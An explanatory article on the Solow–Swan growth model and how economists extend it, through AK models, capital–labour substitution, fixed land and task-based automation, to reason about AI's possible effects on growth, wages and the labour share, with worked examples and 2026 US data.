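# The Solow–Swan growth model as a baseline for reasoning about AI-driven growth

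## How the Solow–Swan model works

The Solow–Swan growth model describes mathematically how saving, population and technology determine an economy's output over decades. It is named after the economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, who each published a paper on long-run growth in 1956. Much economic work on how artificial intelligence (AI) might change growth starts from the model's equations and alters one or two of them.

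The Solow–Swan model is an attempt to explain why incomes keep rising, which they did not do for most of history. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), income per person in Sweden and Britain hardly grew between the early 14th century and the start of the 18th, despite inventions such as the printing press. Since the early 19th century, it has grown by almost 2% a year in many industrialised countries, enough to double within a working life. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports the same pace in the United States for nearly 150 years, with income per person rising from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, after adjusting for inflation. Workers also have far more machinery than their great-grandparents had, but in the Solow–Swan model this accumulation is much more an effect of growth than a cause.

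### Output and diminishing returns

A production function is a formula that gives the output an economy can make from its inputs. A common version, called Cobb–Douglas, is

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Here Y is output per year, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1. A is the level of labour-augmenting technology. Doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers, so AL is the number of "effective workers".

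The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and effective workers doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, justify this by arguing that a second Earth, with its own labour and capital, would presumably double output. Capital alone has diminishing returns. With α at one third, doubling the number of machines for the same workers raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times as many machines.

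The exponent α also describes how income is divided between owners of capital and workers. If firms compete for machines and workers, each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output. Owners of capital then receive a fraction α of income, called the capital share, and workers receive the remaining 1 − α, called the labour share. For rich countries, these shares are usually rounded to one third and two thirds.

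### The steady state

Each year people save and invest a fraction s of output Y, and a fraction δ of the capital stock K wears out, so the capital stock changes by sY − δK. The number of workers grows at rate n and technology at rate g, so the number of effective workers grows at n + g. In *Lecture notes in macroeconomics* (Groth, 2015), the saving rate is constant and n and g are set outside the model.

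Capital per effective worker, k = K/(AL), is the quantity to follow. Its growth rate is that of capital minus that of effective workers, or sY/K − δ − n − g. Output per effective worker is k^α, so Y/K equals k^α/k, and multiplying through by k gives the central equation of the model:

change in k = sk^α − (n + g + δ)k

The first term is investment per effective worker. The second is the investment needed to stand still, because it must replace worn-out machines and also equip the new effective workers. When k is small, investment exceeds this requirement and k rises. But investment flattens out as k grows, owing to diminishing returns, while the requirement goes up in a straight line. The two meet at a single positive value of k. That is the steady state, the point at which capital per effective worker stops changing because new investment only offsets depreciation, population growth and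 technical progress. Setting the equation to zero gives

k = [s/(n + g + δ)]^(1/(1−α)) and K/Y = s/(n + g + δ)

Once k is constant, output per effective worker is constant too, so output per person grows at the rate of technological progress, g. The saving rate affects the level of output per person along this path, but not its growth rate.

### What more saving buys

With a saving rate of 24%, α of one third, population growth of 1%, technical progress of 2% and depreciation of 5%, the steady-state capital–output ratio is 0.24/0.08, or 3. Jones reports the same ratio for the broadest measure of US capital. In the steady state, income per person grows at 2% a year.

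If the saving rate permanently doubles to 48%, the capital–output ratio rises toward 6. Income per effective worker equals the capital–output ratio raised to the power α/(1−α), which is one half in this example, so long-run income per person rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

| Years after saving doubles | Capital–output ratio | Income per person, against the old path | Growth of income per person |
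|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | no change | 4.7% |
| 13 | 4.5 | +22% | 2.9% |
| 26 | 5.3 | +32% | 2.4% |
| 39 | 5.6 | +37% | 2.2% |
| Long run | 6.0 | +41% | 2.0% |

The 13-year steps come from the central equation. Rewritten for the capital–output ratio, it shows that the gap to the steady state closes at a rate of (1 − α)(n + g + δ), here 5.3% a year, which halves the gap every 13 years. An investment boom can therefore look much like a new era of growth for a couple of decades. But at a saving rate of 48%, so much output goes into maintaining and extending the capital stock that long-run consumption per person ends up about 3% lower than before, even though output per person is higher.

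Economists call the result a level effect because income moves to a higher path parallel to the old one. A growth effect would instead make the path steeper. Many disagreements about AI and the economy are about which of the two effects a given forecast describes.

### AI as a one-off gain in productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that more capital or labour does not explain. In the production function above, TFP is A^(1−α), the term that multiplies the contributions of K and L. Suppose that AI raises TFP by 10% once and has no further effect on it.

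A one-time 10% rise in TFP raises output by 10% immediately. People save more out of their higher income, and the capital stock grows until the capital–output ratio is back at 3. By then output has risen by a factor of 1.1^(1/(1−α)), or 1.1^1.5, which is about 15%. Half of the extra five percentage points arrive within roughly 13 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the same multiplier for continuing progress, where long-run growth in output per worker equals TFP growth divided by 1 − α. A single improvement, however, leaves long-run growth at 2%.

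*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb to show how a new technology can raise productivity growth temporarily, and credits the reasoning to Solow's 1956 paper. Better lighting made nearly all work safer and easier, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, the extra growth disappeared, but productivity stayed at its higher level.

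Arnon (2025) makes a similar forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Arnon multiplied the share of the economy that AI is likely to affect by the expected cost savings, then spread the gain over time based on how earlier technologies were adopted. In this forecast, AI's contribution to annual TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades, except for a lasting boost of less than 0.04 points as faster-growing sectors become a larger part of the economy. Arnon projects that both TFP and GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Because the two gains are equal, they leave little room for additional capital to raise output further. With the multiplier above, a 3.7% gain in TFP would eventually raise output by about 5.6%, which is larger but still modest. The forecast also leaves out any effect of AI on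 innovation, a more serious omission that Arnon acknowledges.

### A lasting rise in technical progress

If AI instead raised g permanently from 2% to 3%, growth in income per person would rise to about 2.7% at once and then climb towards 3%. The capital–output ratio would settle lower, at 2.7, because the effective workforce would grow faster while the saving rate stayed the same. This would lower income per effective worker by about 6%, but faster growth would soon outweigh the loss. After 40 years, income per person would be 41% above its old path, the most that doubling the saving rate could achieve. After a century, it would be more than two and a half times as high as on the old path.

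Baily and colleagues point out that a technology that keeps improving, or sets off further inventions, turns the Solow model's fixed target into a moving one. A series of overlapping level effects can look like a higher g for as long as the series lasts, so a decade of fast growth would not show whether g itself had risen.

Growth accounting, a method associated with Solow's 1957 work, separates the sources of past growth. Jones divides growth in output per hour into contributions from the capital–output ratio, workers' skills, and TFP measured in labour-augmenting units. This method credits technology with the capital that people accumulate because technology has made them richer. Output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. The capital–output ratio contributed 0.1 percentage points of that, changes in the composition of the workforce 0.3, and TFP 2.0. This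 is what one would expect of an economy near its steady state, but the model leaves the four fifths of growth attributed to TFP unexplained. TFP is a residual, and Jones recalls that it has been called the "measure of our ignorance".

The early US data from the AI boom look more like capital accumulation than faster technical progress. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster observe that output per hour has grown solidly during the surge in AI investment, while TFP has grown only modestly. Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew about 2.5% over the four quarters to early 2026, while TFP grew only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. If nothing else changed, the boost to growth in the model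 would fade as the capital–output ratio settled. But Abdelrahman and Foerster found a similar gap between output per hour and TFP growth in the mid-1990s, early in what became a sustained productivity boom, so the current gap is weak evidence against a later rise in TFP.

### The Kaldor facts

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed several regularities that any theory of growth should reproduce. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates. The return on capital, the capital–output ratio and the division of income between capital and labour show no trend.

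All of these hold in the Solow–Swan steady state. Output and capital per worker both grow at g, so their ratio is constant and, with a constant capital share, the return to capital is constant too. In the worked example, the return before depreciation is the capital share of one third divided by the capital–output ratio of 3, or 11.1%. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, report the same return for the postwar United States, with a capital–output ratio of 2.89 and a labour share of 68%.

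They also point out that Kaldor's article presents no data, and their own check of American and British figures up to 2017 found exceptions. Growth has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, the British capital–output ratio has risen, and the American labour share has fallen since 1990. They still judge Kaldor's facts a good first description. The falling labour share matters most for reasoning about AI, because we would also expect it to fall if machines were taking over work.

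Technical progress must be labour-augmenting for these facts to hold, for a reason that depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ between capital and labour is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of capital relative to wages leads firms to use 0.5% more capital relative to labour. Inputs with σ below 1 are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Left and right shoes, with σ of zero, are the extreme case. Inputs with σ above 1 are gross substitutes, and the plentiful one can drive output. The Cobb–Douglas formula has σ of exactly 1, so its income shares never change. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and shorter version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take the evidence to show that σ between capital and labour is currently no higher than 1.

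Suppose σ is below 1 and technology improves machines but not workers. With a constant saving rate, capital ends up growing as fast as output, so better machines would make effective capital grow faster than output. Capital would become ever more plentiful relative to labour, its share of income would shrink towards zero, and output per person would approach a ceiling. For growth and income shares to stay steady, effective labour has to grow as fast as capital. Since the number of workers grows only at n, technology must make up the difference by augmenting labour. Trammell and Korinek credit this result to Hirofumi Uzawa, who published it in 1961. When σ is exactly 1, the distinction disappears because any improvement in machines has the same effect as some improvement in workers, which is why the 10% rise in TFP above could count as a rise in A.

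### Where AI could break the model

Steady growth in the model rests on three assumptions that were reasonable enough in 1956. The first is that nobody can accumulate labour. An economy can add to its stock of machines by investing part of its output, but its workforce grows at the rate n however much it saves. AI systems and robots that work as people do would be labour that firms could build.

The second is that capital can replace labour only at the margin and with diminishing returns. If AI raised the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) well above 1, or let machines take over one task after another, a shortage of workers might no longer limit output.

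The third is that nothing in the model affects g, the rate of technical progress. In reality, people do research, and they use equipment to do it. If AI can do research as well, g depends on how much capital the economy has, and the saving rate could affect long-run growth after all.

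## When capital can replace labour

Robots and AI systems able to do workers' jobs could free capital from diminishing returns. In the September 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek begin with the extreme case, in which capital and labour are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Here A has a new meaning, the output that one unit of capital produces in a year without workers. B is the output of one worker without machines. Since one unit of output can be turned into one unit of capital, A is also the number of machines that one machine could build in a year.

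### How the steady state disappears

Capital still changes by sY − δK each year. Putting the new formula in place of Y and dividing by K gives

growth rate of capital = sA − δ + sBL/K

The last term shrinks as machines come to outnumber workers, which leaves sA − δ. In the Solow–Swan model, output per unit of capital falls until the economy reaches its steady state, but here it cannot fall below A. If sA is greater than n + g + δ, where g is now the growth rate of B, capital outgrows the effective workforce forever and there is no steady state.

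Output is then almost entirely AK, which is why economists call this the AK model. Capital has no diminishing returns, output growth tends to sA − δ, and the labour share, BL/(AK + BL), tends to zero. Workers produce as much as before, but machines produce far more. A higher saving rate now raises growth permanently, whereas doubling it in the Solow–Swan example raised the level of long-run income by 41% but not its growth rate.

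| Output per unit of capital (A) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth at a saving rate of 24% | Growth at a saving rate of 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 years | 3% | 11% |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 7% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 year | 19% | 43% |
| 1.46 | 8 months | 30% | 65% |

These rates assume depreciation of 5% a year. The economy in the earlier example also produced a third of a unit of output per unit of capital, but it needed workers to do so. Machines that matched this without workers would produce growth of 3% a year, the same rate that economy already had from population growth of 1% and technical progress of 2%. So perfect substitution does not guarantee fast growth. To reach 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth in forecasts, A has to be about 1.46.

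Growth accelerates if A rises, because the growth rate sA − δ rises with it. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. If machines improved by 2% a year, A would take about 75 years to rise from 1/3 to 1.46, compared with about 15 years at 10%. Output stays finite at every date, but its growth rate has no upper limit.

Inventors would also have good reason to work on A. The most profitable inventions make workers more productive while labour is the scarce input, but improving machines becomes more profitable once they can do without workers. Higher returns might lead people to save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about people's willingness to postpone consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

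### Imperfect substitutes

Perfect substitution means an infinite elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour. For any other value except exactly 1, economists commonly use the formula

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. When σ is above 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1, and output per unit of capital again has a floor, equal to a^(1/ρ) × A. When σ is below 1 there is no floor, and a shortage of labour eventually stops growth.

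The floor on output per unit of capital can be very low. Suppose σ between capital and labour rises to 2 in the earlier example, where the capital share and output per unit of capital are both one third. As capital becomes abundant, output per unit of capital falls towards 1/27. With a saving rate of 24%, investment would then add less than 1% a year to the capital stock, but depreciation and the growing effective workforce require 8%. The economy therefore still has a steady state until capital becomes nine times as productive, and growth of 30% a year requires capital to be about 39 times as productive. Raising σ above 1 makes growth without more labour possible, but the change may take a long time to matter.

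### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap AI would have to be for explosive growth. They hold technology fixed and let the economy invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital:

Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

change in L = sfY/c − δL

change in K = s(1 − f)Y − δK

In these equations, A is TFP, L counts human and AI workers together, c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and f is the fraction of investment that goes into AI. Machines still have diminishing returns for a given number of workers, but the economy can now build workers too. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, so this is an AK model with two kinds of capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI.

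Erdil and Besiroglu fit the model to the United States in 2019, with output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. Ignoring depreciation, they find that growth equals 1,262 × s/c^0.7, which reaches 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

The cost estimate assumes that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which is estimated to perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker would then cost $15,000. Growth would be about 1.5 times the saving rate, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough for growth of about 30%. Western countries have often saved that much.

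The result is sensitive to the cost, as the following saving rates for 30% growth show.

| Cost per AI worker | Assumption | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | Hardware prices kept halving every 2.5 years until late 2026 | 11% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 20% |
| $37,500 | Full cost of the chip and three years of energy | 38% |
| $115,000 | Their estimate plus a $100,000 industrial robot | 83% |
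| $150,000 | The brain performs 10^16 operations per second | 100% |

The $6,000 figure is an extrapolation from a price trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, not a market price. They based their own estimate on Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, plus another $30,000 for energy over three years. At 40% of capacity, one chip could support 1.6 AI workers. That comes to nearly $19,000 per worker for the chip alone and $37,500 with energy, so $15,000 looks low as a purchase price. The calculation also leaves out heavy demand for chips, which would push prices up.

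Depreciation also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as negligible, but acknowledge that if AI systems and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. Chips with a three-year life lose value at about that rate. But AI software might become more efficient than the brain, which would lower the cost of an AI worker by more than any of these corrections raise it.

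Another objection is that it is unclear what all the extra output would consist of. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same things. AI workers would add output without adding consumers, so consumption per person would have to rise sharply. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI does not also speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest would multiply output many times without any new technology.

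Firms would start using such workers long before they became this cheap. In a related model, Trammell and Korinek show that a machine able to do everything a worker does is worth building once its price falls below (1 − α)/α times the capital per worker. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, and assuming the machines last as long as other capital, this threshold is about $900,000. At that price and a saving rate of 24%, investment would yield growth of only 2% a year before depreciation, too little to sustain growth by itself. The threshold rises with capital per worker, and therefore with wages. If such machines can be built at all, ordinary growth will eventually make them profitable.

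### Land and natural resources

Even if an economy can build its own workers, it cannot build land. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource W, which they call land for short, to the production function:

Y = A F(K, L)^α W^(1−α)

F combines capital and labour, which are now gross substitutes, and A is again TFP. This is the Solow–Swan model with land in the place of labour. Capital once more has diminishing returns, and long-run growth is

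growth rate of output = g_A/(1 − α)

where g_A is the growth rate of TFP. With a constant population, the same formula holds in the original model, where α is one third and output grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP. Natural resources, however, earn less than 5% of income. If they earn exactly 5%, full automation raises α to 0.95 and output grows 20 times as fast as TFP, about 13 times the original rate. The 2% technical progress in the earlier example corresponds to TFP growth of 1.33%, so output growth would rise from 2% to about 27% a year. With a resource share of 10%, it would be only 13%.

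Physical limits still seem distant. Trammell and Korinek calculate that humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before running out of energy or land, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% annual growth, a hundredfold increase would take less than 18 years. Such limits would cut explosive growth short but would not prevent it from starting.

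The formula with a constant resource share may be too optimistic, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between resources and everything else. If that elasticity were 0.5 and resources started with 5% of income, output could never rise more than twentyfold, however many machines people built. Once output had risen tenfold, owners of land and resources would receive half of all income. From then on, growth would depend increasingly on inventions that make better use of resources.

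Some evidence supports this less favourable case. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 in the short run, though they rise over longer periods. Resources' share of income may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth if AI automates both production and research, since resources slow growth only once their share has risen considerably.

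### What happens to wages

The labour share can fall without wages falling, because workers could receive a shrinking fraction of a rapidly growing total. In the perfect-substitutes model, a worker earns B, the output one more worker adds, no matter how many machines there are. Wages stagnate unless workers themselves become more productive. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone.

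If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, adding machines raises wages. When the workforce and B are constant, wages grow at the growth rate of output divided by σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ were 2 and output grew by 30% a year, wages would grow by 15% a year, even as the labour share shrank towards zero.

Wages can also fall. Suppose an economy has one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital from equipment into robots until the two earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If equipment receives one third of income in the sector that employs people, every doubling of robot productivity lowers wages by about 29%. Workers' productivity would have to grow at least half as fast as that of robots to keep wages from falling.

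Fixed land worsens the outlook for wages because people and machines have to share it. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate when technology improves both equally and fall towards zero when it improves only machines. If they are imperfect substitutes and the land share is 5%, wages still rise when only machines improve, as long as σ between capital and labour is below 20. None of these models shows how much people will pay for services specifically because a human provides them. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport and religious services as examples, and note that total spending on horses has not approached zero since the arrival of the car.

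### Is substitution visible yet?

Trammell and Korinek base their view that capital and labour are not yet gross substitutes on Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' 2022 review of estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another review, which finds a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between capital and labour in the United States. The economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that σ is already above 1, but this is a minority view. All these estimates describe past technology, so they are better evidence about the present than about what AI could do.

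In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was leading towards ever faster growth. If so, growth should be speeding up, computers and software should make up a rapidly rising share of capital, and the capital share of income should be climbing. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary of the results, growth was not speeding up and information technology's share of capital was not rising rapidly. The capital share of income had risen only modestly, and other forces could easily explain the rise. One of these two economists has since extended the analysis to 2025 and reached the same conclusions.

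Productivity figures for 2026 do not show a clear break either. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts average annual growth at 2.1% both since late 2019 and since 1947. Growth has therefore picked up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but only to its long-run pace. Single quarters are a poor guide because the rate varies widely between them. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 1.4% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third.

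The labour share looks more like what the substitution models predict. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which the share is below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' separate measure for nonfarm businesses was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947.

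The productivity figures and the labour share cannot isolate the effect of AI. Output per hour also rises when firms install ordinary equipment, reorganise or shed less productive work. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Much of the AI investment has also gone on imported servers, which add nothing to GDP when firms buy them because statisticians subtract imports from investment.

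The labour share began to decline in the early 2000s, long before generative AI. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) finds that its fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier business cycles and occurred within industries, rather than through a shift towards industries that employ fewer people. Tax rules also play a part. According to econjared's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to business owners reporting income from their own work as profit.

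Substitution strong enough to drive economy-wide growth should both lower the labour share and speed up growth, but so far only the first has clearly happened. A possible exception is an economy in which machines build more machines without people, while consumer goods still require labour in Cobb–Douglas fashion. Capital growth of 30% a year would then raise consumption by 10% a year without changing the labour share of consumer-goods income. Early signs of this would appear in the industries that make robots and computers, but Trammell and Korinek report that an examination of those supply chains up to 2025 found little evidence of it.

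## Automating some tasks but not others

Machines take over work one task at a time. Combine harvesters replaced the people who threshed grain by hand, but farmers still choose what to plant. The production functions above leave this out because they treat work as a single input that machines can replace either well or badly. To represent it, economists use task models, which divide production into many tasks and assign each one to people or to machines.

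### Zeira's model

The economist Joseph Zeira published one of the first task models in 1998. In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues use, output is

Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × Xₙ^αₙ

Each X is the amount of one task, A is TFP and the exponents add up to 1. A worker can do one unit of any task. Once inventors have found a way to automate a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. If α is the sum of the exponents on the automated tasks, the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to

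Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

This is still the Cobb–Douglas function, but α is now the share of production that machines have taken over. Each newly automated task raises α. Since α is also capital's share of income, this shifts income from workers to owners of capital. It also raises long-run growth in income per person, which equals TFP growth divided by 1 − α. With TFP growth of 1.33% a year, as in the earlier example, income per person grows by 2% a year when α is one third, 2.7% when it is one half and 4% when it is two thirds.

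Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so Zeira's model implies that growth and the capital share should have been rising ever since. That conflicts with the Kaldor facts, in which both are roughly steady.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one way to reconcile automation with this record. If people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated fraction stays constant, and so do growth and the capital share. Web development, for example, did not exist a few decades ago. Trammell and Korinek accept that new tasks have partly offset automation, but argue that people have a finite set of abilities, and that machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

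### Tasks as weak links

Aghion and colleagues change the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks. In Zeira's formula it is 1, so enough of one task can make up for very little of another. They set it below 1, which makes tasks gross complements. The hardest tasks then become weak links, meaning essential tasks that limit total output however well the others are done. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times as productive, because the computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

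Suppose machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest. Spreading K machines and L workers evenly over their tasks gives K/b machines for each automated task and L/(1 − b) workers for each remaining one. Leaving out other technical progress, output is

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ between tasks is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

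1/Y = b²/K + (1 − b)²/L

This is a neoclassical production function, the general type that the Solow–Swan model uses, with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to capital and labour separately. The only difference is that K/b² replaces capital and L/(1 − b)² replaces effective workers.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 100 workers and 300 machines, and each machine does as much of an automated task as a worker would.

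| Tasks automated | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50 | 6 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 75 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

When σ is 0.5, combining the tasks is like finding the average speed of a journey whose stages cover equal distances. Travelling half the stages at 6 km/h and half at 2 km/h gives an average of 3 km/h, which is much closer to the slower speed.

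### Why automation augments labour

In this model, automation has the same effect as having more workers and fewer machines.

When the number of automated tasks rises from 50 to 75, the part of the journey that depends on people becomes half as long. The same workers now concentrate on half as many tasks, so they also cover it twice as fast. This part therefore takes a quarter of the time, as if there were four times as many workers. The machines' part becomes one and a half times as long, and each task has only two thirds as many machines, so this part takes 2.25 times as much time, as if more than half the machines had been lost. Output still rises by a third because labour was the scarcer input.

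Automation can also produce steady growth. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, 1 − b shrinks by 1% a year and the number of effective workers, L/(1 − b)², grows by 2% a year even with a constant population. The loss of effective capital fades as b approaches 1, because b² levels off. The economy then behaves like the Solow–Swan model with g equal to 2%, even though automation is the only technical progress.

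For other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, effective labour per worker grows at the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year would yield growth of 1.4% a year. The number of newly automated tasks would shrink every year, and half of the original tasks would still need people after 69 years.

### Baumol's cost disease

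The capital share need not rise towards 100% as machines take over more tasks. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with rapid productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheaper, but people do not buy enough more of them to offset the lower price, so spending shifts towards sectors that improve slowly, including many services. This is known as Baumol's cost disease.

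Aghion and colleagues apply this reasoning to automated tasks. Each newly automated task raises the capital share, but having more machines makes all automated work cheaper, which lowers it. In their simulation of steady 2% growth, the capital share starts at zero and settles near one third. Workers still earn about two thirds of income even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero, because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

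When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, the capital share settles at the inverse of the capital–output ratio. The capital–output ratio of 3 in the first Solow–Swan example therefore also gives a capital share of one third.

Aghion and colleagues add that sufficiently fast automation ends this balance and produces the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. With the earlier saving rate of 24%, depreciation of 5% and population growth of 1%, this happens when machines take over more than about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. The effective workforce then grows by more than 19% a year, faster than the economy can build machines, so capital becomes the scarce input.

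Steady growth also depends on automation being the only form of technical progress. In another simulation, growth accelerates when other technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep the capital share constant. Aghion and colleagues come closer to recent US experience by alternating 30 years of automation with 30 years without any, which can produce a high capital share alongside slow growth. But they chose that pattern to resemble the data, so the fit is weak evidence for the model.

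### Wages as automation nears completion

In the table above, wages rise until machines do half the tasks and then fall back to where they started. At first, automation makes labour more valuable by giving workers more help with the tasks around them. Later, workers crowd into the few remaining tasks while the machines are spread over more tasks. With 75 tasks automated, every task has four machines or four workers, and an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. Automating more tasks would not raise output until the economy had more machines.

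This example holds the number of machines fixed at 300. With 1,200 machines, the wage at 75 automated tasks would be 5.2 rather than 1. Wages fall only when automation gets too far ahead of capital accumulation.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this possibility in 2024 by fitting a similar model to macroeconomic data and letting machines take over all tasks by a finite date. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level once machines and people are perfect substitutes.

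Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust but not the later fall. The fall depends on how the transition unfolds, and how productive people will be relative to machines once automation is complete cannot be determined from past data. Two versions of the production function can fit the same history equally well but predict very different final wages.

### How much past growth came from automation

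Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a richer task model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to estimate how much US growth has depended on automation. They analyse official figures on output, capital and labour for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries over shorter periods. Their list of tasks is fixed, so a satellite-guided tractor counts as a new way of tilling the soil, not as a new task.

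In their model a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, since both methods cost the same at that moment. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

The baseline is workers' own improvement at their tasks, plus any other source of productivity growth.

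In the March 2026 draft, labour-augmenting technology in private business grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over an estimated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ, where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3, gives automation's contribution as 2.4 percentage points. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so improvements in machines must account for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP. With an average capital share of 35%, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti find it plausible that people have improved so little. They argue that today's graduates, without a computer, are probably not much better at inverting matrices than those of 1950.

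They then ask what would have happened if machines had continued to improve after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. The tasks already automated would have kept getting cheaper, and the capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42%. Further improvements to machines would have added almost nothing to output, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared.

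The estimated losses are smaller in some industries. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 28% of TFP growth in agriculture. Freezing it in 1987 would have removed at least 20% in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms had been unable to use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors would probably have redirected their efforts. The minimum also holds only if the tasks machines took over had, on average, higher labour costs than tasks as a whole. They defend this assumption by observing that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as complex calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

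The weakest input is the automation rate. Official statistics do not record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business, the automated fraction rises from about one third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They call this step "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to measure how consistent the answers are.

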